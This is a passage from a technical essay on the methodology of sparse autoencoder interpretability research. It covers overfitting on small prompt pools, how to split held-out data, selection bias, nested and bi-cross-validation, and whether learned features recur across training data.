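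The formula can't be extended to 100 prompts. The smallest buffer used to fit it was 500 times as large as a pool of 2,000 activations, and nothing suggests that the curve keeps the same shape down to that size. For a pool that small and a 16k dictionary, the formula predicts an EV of about −1.2 however long training lasts. A negative EV is possible, and means that the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation.

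### The missing training score

Koriagin and colleagues report EV on held-out activations but not on the training buffer, so the generalisation gap can't be calculated from their results. The 6 points lost with 1 million activations could be due to the SAE fitting details of its buffer that did not carry over, or to the buffer lacking examples of features in the held-out text. A training EV well above 0.64 would favour the first explanation, and one of about 0.58 would favour the second.

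Another limit is that each of the paper's 96 results comes from a single run on one model, with no error bars. The smallest buffer also held about eight activations for every latent in the widest dictionary, so no run had few enough activations for the memorising dictionary to be possible. Buffers of 1 million activations from Llama hold about 30 numbers for every weight in the 16k SAE, whereas the 100-prompt example has about 16 weights for every number.

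No published study seems to report both training and held-out scores for an SAE trained on a small set of language-model activations. The closest result comes from older methods on artificial data. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) generated vectors of 50 numbers, each combining three of 70 known directions. They trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 directions on 300 samples, tested them on 1,000 others, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

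At first, training and test error both fell as the dictionary grew, even beyond the 70 directions that had generated the data. The larger dictionaries also contained closer matches to those directions. Eventually the training error reached zero while the test error rose. More training samples reduced this overfitting. Extra latents can therefore help up to a point even when data are scarce, but finding that point requires plotting both errors. Sulam and colleagues searched for a good code for each sample separately, so their experiment did not test for errors from an SAE's encoder.

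There is a hint from image models that SAEs can overfit. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained SAEs of several sizes on activations from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and COCO, a more varied set of everyday scenes. On COCO, larger dictionaries reconstructed test images better. On CUB, the test error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose with dictionary size, even though training used early stopping based on validation loss. The paper suggests overfitting as the reason, which fits the pattern, but a rising test error alone can't rule out that the larger SAEs trained badly.

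Training an SAE for many passes over the same data does not always do visible harm. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test explained variance of 0.998 for an SAE with 8,192 latents after 100 passes over its training images. However, an SAE could also score that high because it nearly copies its input, or because a few directions hold most of the variance.

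In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), language models overfitted when trained on the same text more than about eight times, and further repetition made it worse. With heavy repetition, training loss approached zero while validation loss rose, although at the most extreme rates validation loss later fell again. The SAEs in the replay experiments tolerated far more passes. One possible reason is that each activation gives an SAE thousands of numbers to reconstruct, while each token gives a language model only one correct answer to learn. If so, the tolerance should shrink as the pool of activations becomes small compared with the number of weights, and an SAE trained for thousands of passes on 2,000 activations would probably show a large gap between training and held-out performance.

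A researcher could test this with little compute by training SAEs of one width on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, with the same number of presentations each time, and recording EV on both the training prompts and new ones. The nearest-neighbour baseline would show how much of the held-out score a dictionary could get just by storing training activations.

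## Which data must be held out?

The gap between training and held-out scores measures overfitting only if the held-out prompts played no part in making the dictionary. Prompts can play a part without being trained on, either because a researcher used them to choose settings or latents, or because their activations are exact copies of activations in the training set.

### Scoring a dictionary on its own training data

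Training fits a dictionary to the accidents of its sample as well as to anything general, so its score on that sample is too high. The size of the error is easiest to see when there is nothing general to learn. Suppose each activation is pure noise, made of n = 2,304 independent random numbers, and the dictionary has a single direction that can take any strength, positive or negative. On new noise, every direction explains 1/2,304 of the variance, or 0.043%. But training picks the direction that best suits its own m activations. A result from random matrix theory, which Owen and Perry (2009) use in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, puts the share of variance explained on those activations at about

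(√m + √n)² / mn

With 100 activations this is 1.46%, or 34 times the true figure. With 10,000 it is still about twice the true figure, and with a million it is about 10% too high.

An SAE fits thousands of directions, so its training score can be much more misleading, as with the memorising dictionary in the previous section. A low training score is still informative, because a dictionary that fails on the activations it was trained on will probably not do better on others.

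### Choosing latents and settings on the test prompts

A researcher can also make the same error after training, by using the test prompts to decide what to report. A well-known example comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in around 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often select some voxels for closer study. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for using the same data for both the selection and the later analysis.

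In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first example, people looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or, in another task, whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the recordings to select voxels that responded differently in at least two conditions. They then split the recordings properly, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers.

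Selecting the voxels without using the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to the chance level of 50%. On the real recordings, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object. So the finding about the task was false, and the finding about the kind of object was true but exaggerated.

The same thing can happen with SAEs. Suppose 200 prompts have random labels, 100 of each, and the values of 16,384 latents are independent noise. A researcher keeps the 50 latents that correlate best with the labels over all 200 prompts, trains a classifier on half of the prompts and tests it on the other half. By chance, in roughly the same way in both halves, each of these latents averages about 0.23 standard deviations above its mean for one label and as far below it for the other. One such latent barely predicts the label, but a classifier that combines all 50 will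 be right on more than 90% of the test prompts.

The damage depends on how many candidates the researcher chooses from. If N candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error s, the best score will on average be too high by at most about

s√(2 ln N)

Choosing a sparsity level or a stopping point on the test prompts is usually a much smaller mistake than choosing a latent on them. If someone picks one of 40 trained SAEs by its accuracy on 8,000 test prompts, the standard error is at most 0.56 percentage points, and the choice adds at most about 1.5 points to the measured accuracy. If they pick one of 16,384 latents by its accuracy on 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, and the choice can add up to about 22. A latent with no relation to the labels could then easily appear to be 70% accurate.

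Overfitting is harder to measure in labels. Suppose a latent responds to European capitals but fires on only five test prompts, four of which mention Paris. Someone who reads those prompts may label it "Paris", and that label will score well on the same five prompts even though it is too narrow.

Reusing the data that guided selection can bias a test even when the test makes a different comparison. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels whose readings in A were high by chance were more likely to be selected. Similarly, a researcher might select latents that fire more on English refusals than on ordinary English text, then reuse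 those English refusals to compare English with French. Latents that respond equally to both languages will tend to appear to respond more to English.

Selecting on a baseline measurement has a similar effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a manipulation and then find that the groups respond differently to it. An SAE researcher could make this mistake by taking the latents that fire most before fine-tuning and measuring how much they change. Some of those latents fired strongly on those prompts only by chance, so on average the selected latents will fire less on other prompts even if fine-tuning did nothing.

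Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 papers, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They don't conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since the affected result may not have mattered to the claim or the distortion may have been small. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for SAE papers.

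### When reusing the data is acceptable

Some methodologists think the rule against reusing data is often too broad. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) argues that using data more than once does not always invalidate statistical inference. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against reuse only when the selection and the test statistic would be related even if there were no real effect.

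A small prompt pool can still be reused in several ways. Without looking at the labels, a researcher can discard latents that fire on fewer than ten prompts, and then test the rest against the labels. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, this filter can't favour latents that match them by chance. The researcher can also train the SAE on all the activations, including those from the test prompts, as long as the training doesn't use the labels. The classifier's test is then still a fair check of whether the activations and labels are related. However, its accuracy applies to prompts that the SAE was trained on, and reconstruction on those prompts is no longer a held-out result.

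A researcher can also account for the selection by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the whole search each time. If the best latent usually reaches about 70% on shuffled labels, 72% on the real labels is weak evidence and 90% is strong evidence. This method uses every prompt, which is useful when there are only 100. However, it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the latent's accuracy or show how the latent performs on other kinds of prompt.

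### Splitting by token, prompt, template or source

Even a researcher who makes no choices on the test data can mistakenly split the data by token instead of by prompt. Pooling all the activations and assigning them at random is the easiest method, but it puts tokens from the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the more general mistake of treating related observations, such as several measurements from one subject, as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. With 20 tokens from each of 100 test prompts, error bars that treat the 2,000 tokens as independent could be too small by a factor of up to about 4.5.

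| Split by | What training and test data can still share | What a good test score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The same prompts | Other tokens in known prompts |
| Prompt | Templates, openings and names | New prompts from known templates |
| Template | Names, topics and the author's habits | New templates from a known source |
| Source | The language and general subject | Text from other sources |

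Splitting by prompt is usually enough for a claim about more text of the same kind, if the prompts are independent passages. It is much less reliable for prompts made from templates, because prompts with the same opening have identical activations over that opening. Take this pair, modelled on the positive and negative indirect-object prompts that O'Neill and Bui used:

- When Anna and Tom left the office, Anna handed the keys to
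- When Anna and Tom left the office, Peter handed the keys to

If each word and the comma count as one token, both prompts have 13 tokens and the first eight are the same. If a random split by prompt puts the first prompt in the training set and the second in the test set, eight of the 13 test activations are exact copies of training activations. The last four tokens also match, but their activations differ because a different name comes before them.

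The copies hide overfitting. Let c be the share of test activations that are copies, and assume that copies and new activations have equal variance. Then

measured EV = c × (EV on training activations) + (1 − c) × (EV on new activations)

If the dictionary explains 95% of the variance in its training activations and 55% in new ones, the true gap is 40 percentage points. With c = 8/13, the measured explained variance on the test set is about 80%, so the gap appears to be only 15 points.

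Averaging the activations over each prompt, as O'Neill and Bui do, removes the exact copies, but eight of the 13 vectors in each average are still the same. The overlap can be larger in chat models if every prompt starts with the same instructions. With 200 tokens of fixed instructions and 20 tokens from the user, 91% of the activations are the same in every prompt. Many models also insert a marker at the start of every text, and its activation will be in both sets however the researcher splits the prompts.

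A researcher can remove exact copies by dropping each test token if a training prompt begins with the same tokens up to and including that one, but this leaves near copies. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) approximates many of GPT-2 small's activations on indirect-object sentences as the average activation plus one vector for each of the two names and one for their order. A prompt with a new pair of names may therefore contain hardly anything new if both names appear in the training set.

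What to hold out also depends on the claim. A latent that supposedly represents the name Mary should be tested on new sentences about Mary, while one that supposedly represents whoever receives the gift should be tested on new names. For a quantity such as temperature, the difficulty of the test depends on which values are held out. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, used templates with one varying slot and found that activations for temperatures, ages and colours lie along curves or surfaces. Their SAEs often covered these shapes with latents that each respond to a limited range of values. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the temperatures between 0 and 60 degrees, most of them will have close neighbours in the training set. Holding out everything above 50 degrees is a harder test, because the SAE may have no latent for that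 range.

### How some studies split their data

Makelov and colleagues' indirect-object dataset is a good example of splitting by template. They wrote three templates and used two for training and one for testing. They also divided 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places equally between the two sets, so the test prompts combine an unseen template with unseen words.

Dividing the names between the training and test sets matters because every template begins with "Then," followed by a name. The activation at that name depends only on the name and the "Then," before it, so even 28,000 prompts would contain at most 216 different activations at that position. A random split by prompt would have put nearly all of these activations in both sets. The test template still opens with the same word as the training templates and was written by the same people, so this split doesn't show how well a dictionary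 would do on sentences from elsewhere.

They were less strict in choosing SAEs. They trained the task-specific SAEs on 20,000 examples and evaluated them on 8,000. To choose the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint, they used scores on test data, including how well the model still did the task with the SAE's reconstructions. They had only four penalties to choose from, so the resulting scores are probably only slightly too high.

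They also trained SAEs on 250 million activations from general web text and measured sparsity and recovered performance on 81,920 activations that the SAEs had not seen. They don't state whether the unseen activations came from new documents. If they used whole passages, which were up to 512 tokens long, the test set could contain as few as 160 passages. They retrained some of the SAEs with a different penalty when the scores were poor, which is another choice based on results.

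These web-text SAEs also reconstructed activations from the indirect-object sentences, in effect a test on a new source. They preserved the model's performance notably less well than the SAEs trained on the task. A good score on more web text would not have been enough to predict how well they worked on this narrow kind of prompt.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) trained its sparse autoencoder for 100 passes over the data, so holding out data was important. It assigned 80% of its 10,000 images to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. Each image gives 49 activations, one for each patch, and all 49 are kept in the same set. The image classifier was trained on the same training images as the autoencoder, so the test images were new to both networks. The training and test sets each contain all 70 aircraft families, so the test covers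 new pictures of families seen in training.

After training, however, the study used the test images for everything else. It interpreted each latent from the 50 test patches that activated it most strongly, and used these patches to choose eight latents for closer study. It then removed each chosen latent and measured the effect on the same 50 patches. The descriptions and removal effects are therefore not held-out results, unlike the explained variance.

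The study compares removing each latent with removing a random one. This control is probably too easy to beat, because a random latent may be inactive on those patches, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing. A better control would be to remove another latent that fires about as strongly on the same patches. The researcher could also choose and describe the latents on the validation images and use the test images only for the removals.

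*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, September 2026) looks for a latent related to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of independent judgement. The researchers chose the latent without using the prompts for their first behavioural tests. They used SAEs that others had trained on three Qwen3.5 models, so they did not have to hold out data for training one.

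For each model, Wang, Zou and Wu had 250 requests in each of seven domains, such as bad plans, false factual premises and faulty reasoning. The model wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to each request. In every domain, they used the first 200 complete pairs to find the latent and the next 50 prompts to test whether it changed the model's behaviour, for a total of 1,400 discovery pairs and 350 held-out prompts. They used only the discovery pairs to choose the latent with the largest average difference between the two answers.

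Using held-out prompts avoids the error of choosing and testing the latent on the same prompts. But an external language model wrote all the requests, and the same seven domains appear in both sets, so the held-out prompts may be very similar to the discovery prompts. With the same data, a researcher could choose a latent on six domains, test it on the seventh, and repeat this with each domain held out in turn. That would show whether the latent works on a kind of conflict that wasn't used to select it.

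Even when the latent comes from separate data, other choices can depend on the test prompts. Wang, Zou and Wu tried several strengths when adding or subtracting the latent's direction. Reporting only the strength with the best result would make the score too high. They reduce this problem by plotting the results over a range of strengths.

### Nested cross-validation for a small pool

With only 100 prompts, setting aside a single test set takes scarce data away from training, and the result depends heavily on which prompts are in that set. Cross-validation repeats the split so that every prompt is in the test set once. Nested cross-validation also splits the training data within each round, so that the researcher can choose settings without using the current test prompts.

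Suppose the pool has five templates with 20 prompts each. The procedure is:

1. Group the prompts by template, or by source if the claim is about new sources. Never divide a group between training and test data.
2. Set one template aside as the outer test fold.
3. With the other four, train on three and validate on the fourth, giving each template a turn as the validation set. Use the average validation scores to choose the dictionary's width, its sparsity and the number of training steps.
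4. Train a new SAE on all four templates with those settings.
5. Select latents, write their labels and set any thresholds, using only these four templates.
6. Freeze all of this, then score the SAE and its latents once on the outer test fold. Record the training scores as well.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with each of the other templates as the test fold.
8. Match the selected latents across the five dictionaries, and report all five sets of scores.

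The number of training steps has to come from step 3 because no validation data is left in step 4 to show when to stop training the SAE. If a researcher changes the labels after seeing a poor score in step 6, the test fold has become validation data.

The individual scores can be more useful than their average. If the five held-out EVs are 0.71, 0.68, 0.74, 0.35 and 0.70, the average of 0.64 hides the fact that the dictionary works on four templates and does badly on the other. The usual standard error would also be misleading because it assumes the scores are independent, and any two of the five training sets share three of their four templates.

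With three widths and four sparsity levels, each outer fold needs 48 training runs in step 3 and one in step 4, or 245 runs across all five folds. If each SAE trains in three seconds, the runs take about 12 minutes in total. If each takes 12 hours, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, they take about four months on one graphics card. For SAEs that take this long to train, a single split with separate validation and test sources is more practical, and large datasets make it easier to set aside enough text.

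Nested cross-validation tests a procedure for making dictionaries, and the five folds may produce different dictionaries with different settings. If the researcher then trains a final SAE on all 100 prompts, no prompts remain to test it. The cross-validated scores are still a reasonable guide to its performance on a new template, though they may slightly understate it because each fold's SAE was trained on less data.

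### Hiding part of each activation

Even with a proper split, a more flexible SAE dictionary can get a better held-out score without its directions being any closer to the model's real features. This is because the SAE receives the whole held-out activation as input and has to output the same activation. Most prediction tests hide the answer. For example, a researcher testing whether a model can predict house prices gives it the details of a house but not the price.

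The held-out reconstruction score partly rewards flexibility, because a larger dictionary gives the SAE more directions to choose from. If the SAE could find the best code with at most k active latents for every activation, adding directions to a finished dictionary could never increase its error on training data or new data, because the code could ignore them. Even random directions can reduce the error. If a researcher adds 10,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions and lets the code use one of them in addition to its usual k latents, the best one will typically remove about 0.6% of the remaining error. A real SAE can get worse when it is wider, either because its encoder chooses latents badly or because training gives it a different dictionary.

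Bi-cross-validation, which Owen and Perry developed for simpler models, hides some coordinates as well as some examples. Arrange the activations as rows of a matrix and their coordinates as columns, then divide the matrix into four blocks:

| | Hidden coordinates | Visible coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| New activations | A | B |
| Training activations | C | D |

The method fits a model to D and uses B and C to predict A. For the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of approximating a matrix with k directions, the prediction is

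Â = B(D̂ₖ)⁺C

where D̂ₖ is the approximation of D with k directions and ⁺ means the pseudo-inverse, a form of division for matrices. Take one training activation, (2, 4), and one new activation, (3, 6), and hide the first coordinate. Then C = 2, D = 4 and B = 6, so the prediction is 6 × 2/4 = 3, which is correct. If the new activation were (5, 6), the prediction would still be 3 and the squared error would be 4. A dictionary that simply copies its input would reconstruct both versions perfectly in an ordinary held-out test.

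Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if the full matrix and D both have rank k, meaning that k directions are enough to build every row. With noisy data, hiding too little tends to favour models that are too large, and hiding too much favours models that are too small. In their simulations, hiding half of the rows and half of the columns worked well.

They also extend the method to nonnegative matrix factorisation, which resembles an SAE because it builds each row by adding positive amounts of learned parts. In an SAE version, the researcher would train the SAE on the visible coordinates of the training activations, then fit a regression that predicts the hidden coordinates from the latents. The regression would fill in the missing part of each decoder direction. The SAE would then encode the visible coordinates of new activations, and the completed decoder would predict the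 hidden ones.

In an ideal case, this would separate real features from copying very well. Suppose the activations consist of 16,384 independent features with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and 32 of them are active at a time with equal strength. The copying dictionary can only predict the hidden half of the coordinates from the visible half by linear regression, which explains about 7% of the variance (1,152/16,384). A dictionary with the true directions could do much better if it can identify the active features from the visible half. This is just about possible, because an active feature gives a signal of around 1, while the largest accidental signal from an inactive one is about 0.65. Real features vary in strength, so the weaker ones would be much harder to identify.

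Owen and Perry's proof doesn't cover SAEs, because it assumes fewer directions than coordinates, and SAEs usually have several times as many directions as coordinates. The regression also needs either more training activations than latents or a penalty on large weights. Otherwise, it can fit the hidden training coordinates perfectly. For example, 2,000 activations are too few for an unpenalised regression with 16,384 latents.

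The method may also miss rare features. Owen and Perry warn that it can choose too few directions when the data contain many small groups, such as near copies of a few rows. If a feature appears in only three prompts and the researcher holds out half of all prompts, the training set may have no example of it. The method can also miss a feature that lies mostly in a few coordinates. For the SVD, Owen and Perry suggest randomly rotating both the rows and the columns. With an SAE, a researcher could safely rotate the coordinates, but rotating the rows would mix activations and destroy the sparsity that the SAE depends on.

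Bi-cross-validation can therefore help to choose an SAE's width and sparsity, but it can't validate a finished SAE, because it trains new ones on only some of the coordinates. A simpler test would keep the finished decoder. For each new activation, the researcher would find a sparse code that fits the visible coordinates, then use the decoder to predict the hidden ones. The copying dictionary would fail completely, because the visible coordinates carry no information about the latents for the hidden ones. However, this test covers only the decoder directions and ignores the encoder, which determines when the latents normally fire.

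Neither test can distinguish between dictionaries that fit equally well. This is a particular problem for the curved sets of activations that Bhalla and colleagues describe. One dictionary might divide temperatures at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and another at 15, 25 and 35, and both could predict the hidden coordinates accurately. Researchers would see the difference only by comparing the latents directly.

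## Do the same features return when the training data change?

A dictionary can reconstruct held-out prompts well even if training on those prompts would have produced different latents. Researchers can only check whether the latents would change by training a second dictionary on other data and matching its latents to those of the first. This check matters most for small prompt pools, because a different set of 100 prompts might have led a researcher to describe different features.

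### Training on 1%, 5% and 10% of the data

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train SAEs on three models, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. They ran web text through each model and trained the SAEs on activations from a middle layer. They used ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires only if its value passes a learned threshold. They trained the reference SAEs on all the activations from 500 million tokens, and the others on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from a stream of that size (5, 25 or 50 million activations).

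For two of the four SAE types, they counted the latents shared with the reference, using the usual threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
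| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The share rises with the amount of data in every row, and for BatchTopK it is still rising quickly at 50 million, though the same SAEs had almost stopped improving on other tests. The next table gives scores for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active per token. Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstruction preserves. Absorption happens when a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent for European cities may not fire on "Paris" because a Paris latent fires instead. A higher score means less absorption.

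| Test | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Editing | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |

The smallest run loses 2.1% of the performance, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%, although loss recovered looks nearly flat. The other scores vary without a clear trend. Across 12 ReLU configurations on Gemma, the 5-million runs scored 0.020 lower than the reference on interpretation and 0.018 lower on probing, and at 50 million neither difference was significant. On absorption, the 5-million runs did better than the reference by 0.098. This may be because specific latents take longest to learn, so a less developed dictionary has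 fewer of them to take over from general ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared only four pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, so a non-significant difference there is weak evidence that more data makes no difference.

These results probably make small prompt pools look better than they are, because the small samples were drawn from the whole stream. For Gemma, 500 million tokens fill about 490,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, and a 1% sample takes about ten tokens from each. A researcher who collected 5 million tokens as complete passages would have only about 4,900 passages and would miss many more of the rare subjects.

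### What has to hold for features to return

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a dictionary trained on part of the data should match one trained on all of it. Let θ stand for all the weights of an SAE. The distance between two dictionaries is

d(θ, θ′) = the smallest value of ‖D(θ) − D(θ′)P‖ over all reorderings P

where D holds the decoder directions, each scaled to length 1. The distance is zero if both dictionaries contain the same directions in some order. They define a distance between encoders in the same way. The theorem concerns a full random sample and a fixed fraction of it, such as 1%. As the full sample grows, both distances between the two trained SAEs shrink to zero, provided that four assumptions hold:

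- Common objective: both runs use the same SAE design and loss, and give each kind of activation the same weight.
- Statistical consistency: as the samples grow, the loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole source, for every possible setting of the weights at once.
- Optimisation consistency: training gets closer and closer to the lowest loss that its sample allows.
- Identifiability: all the SAEs with the lowest possible loss on the source have the same directions, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

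The proof shows how the assumptions work together. Let R be the loss on the whole source and R* its lowest possible value. Let a be the largest difference between the sample loss and R for any weights, and let η be how far above the lowest sample loss training stops. The trained SAE then satisfies

R ≤ R* + 2a + η

Under identifiability, there is a number Δ(ε) above zero such that any dictionary at distance ε or more from the best one has a loss of at least R* + Δ(ε). If 2a + η is smaller than Δ(ε), the trained dictionary must be closer than ε to the best one. Suppose Δ(0.5) is 0.01, a is 0.002 and η is 0.003. Then 2a + η is 0.007, so the trained dictionary is less than 0.5 from the best one. If the same is true of the other run, the two dictionaries are less than 1 apart. But if training stops early, at η = 0.01, then 2a + η is 0.014, which is larger than Δ(0.5), and the argument no longer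 guarantees that the dictionaries are this close.

Identifiability is the hardest assumption to defend. If two different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, Δ is zero at the distance between them, and more data can't bring 2a + η below zero. The rotated directions and cancelling pairs of latents described earlier are exact or near ties. Dictionaries trained identically except for the random seed still differ after billions of tokens, so at least one of the last two assumptions seems to fail in practice.

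Two runs can produce dictionaries with few latents in common either because different solutions are about equally good or because at least one run stopped short of the best solution. A matching score can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the two runs' losses on new data would help. If the losses are nearly equal, the first explanation is more likely. A clear difference means that at least one run stopped short.

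The theorem also gives no convergence rate. It applies to both a 1% sample and a 10% sample as long as the full dataset is large enough, so we can't use it to predict how many latents should return at 5 million activations.

### Too little data or too little training?

The low match at 5 million activations may be partly due to a shorter training run. Ghosh and colleagues write that training uses each selected activation once, with a batch size of 2,048 and the same number of optimisation steps for every budget. These statements can't all be true, because at that batch size one pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps, while one pass over 5 million takes only about 2,400.

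| If the 5-million run used | Updates | Uses of each activation | What differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batches, each activation once | 2,400 | 1 | Less data and much less training |
| The same number of steps, in batches of about 20 | 244,000 | 1 | Less data and noisier updates |
| The same number of steps, in full batches | 244,000 | 100 | Less data only |

The L1 penalty in the ReLU SAEs rises over the first 5,000 steps, so a run that stopped after 2,400 steps would reach only about half the full penalty. For the 16,384-latent SAE on Gemma, a full penalty of 0.060 gave 84 active latents in the reference run, while a penalty of 0.030 gave 271. The 5-million run with the 0.060 setting had 83, so its penalty almost certainly reached full strength. Either the run had more than 2,400 steps, or the researchers shortened the warm-up to fit a short run.

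The similarities between matched latents are also consistent with undertraining. For BatchTopK on Qwen3 8B at 50 million activations, 73% of latents passed the matching test at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's long runs, by contrast, few similarities fell in the middle of the range. We would expect a spread like the one for Qwen3 if many directions were still moving towards their final positions. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, only about 70% of an SAE's latents matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of training, although the loss had hardly changed. Longer training can therefore change which latents a dictionary contains without greatly affecting its reconstruction.

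Starting both SAEs from the same random weights, however, may increase the match between their features. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents from ReLU SAEs, and two of them have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). In a dictionary of at least 16,384 latents, this would almost never happen by chance, so the two SAEs very probably started from the same weights.

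Two SAEs with the same starting weights would share 100% of their latents before training, so some of the matches found after training may be left over from the start. For example, the algorithm paired latent 2782 in one SAE with latent 2782 in the other, although their average similarity is below 0.2 and their descriptions differ. It may have paired them only because they started with the same weights. This is a reason to distrust the 67% figure, which is the share of BatchTopK latents on Gemma that get the same partner whether they are matched by encoder or by decoder.

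Dead latents could be a bigger problem. If a latent in a ReLU SAE never fires in either run, it keeps its initial weights and would count as a perfect match. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention excluding such latents. Their BatchTopK SAEs have an extra loss that trains latents that have stopped firing, so such matches should be rarer. This and the L1 penalty's tendency to break ties might explain some of the difference between 28.4% and 2.2% at 5 million activations.

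The comparison lacks a control pair of 500-million runs with different seeds, so it is hard to judge whether 28.9% is high or low. Two runs with the same seed and the same data in the same order would match completely, even if their latents were meaningless. Judging by Paulo and Belrose's results, two runs with different seeds might share 30–40%, in which case 28.9% at a tenth of the data would look good. The small samples also seem to come from the same stream that trained the reference, so none of these comparisons tests whether features return on separate data.

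### Choosing activations that lie far apart

A researcher limited to a small sample might try to make it as varied as possible. Ghosh and colleagues did this with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already chosen. The method tended to improve descriptions but worsen reconstruction.

Farthest-point sampling favours unusually long activation vectors because they lie far from nearly all the others. With 5 million activations on Gemma, the chosen vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream; with 50 million, they were 19% longer. Random samples had the same average length as the stream. Long activations therefore count for more under farthest-point sampling than in the reference run, which breaks the theorem's assumption of a common objective. The variety this method produces also differs from the variety that comes from choosing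 a wide range of topics.

Sparser codes may also be partly responsible for the better descriptions. Among ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million randomly sampled Gemma activations, one with 158 active latents scored 0.800 on automated interpretation and one with 83 scored 0.829. An SAE trained with farthest-point sampling and the same penalty as the first had 133 active latents and scored 0.807, about what its sparsity alone would predict. At 50 million activations, sparsity seems to explain only part of the gain.

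Sparsity doesn't explain the worse reconstruction, because the random-sample SAE recovered 0.956 of the loss with only 83 active latents, while the same farthest-point SAE recovered 0.934. For a small sample, choosing randomly from as many documents as possible looks like the safer default unless the researcher cares mainly about descriptions.

### Changing the text instead of the amount

The informal GPT-2 experiment also compared several causes of mismatch. It used 73 SAEs, most of them trained on layer 8, and counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction was close enough to any direction in the other dictionary. This test is looser than the one Ghosh and colleagues used, so the percentages can be compared only with each other. The SAEs in this table have 12,288 latents.

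| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 55–56% |
| SAE type | 43–60% |
| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple artificial children's stories, while the other three are large collections drawn mainly from the web. Switching web collections reduced the match more than changing the seed did, even though the SAEs compared across collections appear to have started from the same seed. Width also affected the match. With 3,072 latents, 71–83% matched across seeds, and 73–89% of the latents in a smaller dictionary had a match in a larger one. Most of these figures come from a single pair of training runs, so small differences between them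 mean little, but the effect of changing the training text is large.

The SAEs trained on one web collection still reconstructed the others fairly well, with explained variance (EV) close to 1. But one direction dominates the variance in GPT-2, so EV can stay high even when the error grows severalfold. The squared error on a new web collection was two to three times the error on the SAE's own training collection. If the error rises from 1% to 3% of the variance, EV falls only from 99% to 97%. The SAEs trained on TinyStories did badly on the other collections.

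Dictionaries trained on different corpora may match poorly simply because the corpora cover different subjects. A dictionary trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a latent for Python code, and its absence is no evidence that the Python latent in another dictionary is an artefact. To check whether the dictionaries learned different subjects or divided the same subjects differently, a researcher could run both on a third set of texts and compare only the latents from each that fire often on those texts. If the match stayed low, missing subjects would be a poor explanation.

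### Circuits from resampled prompts

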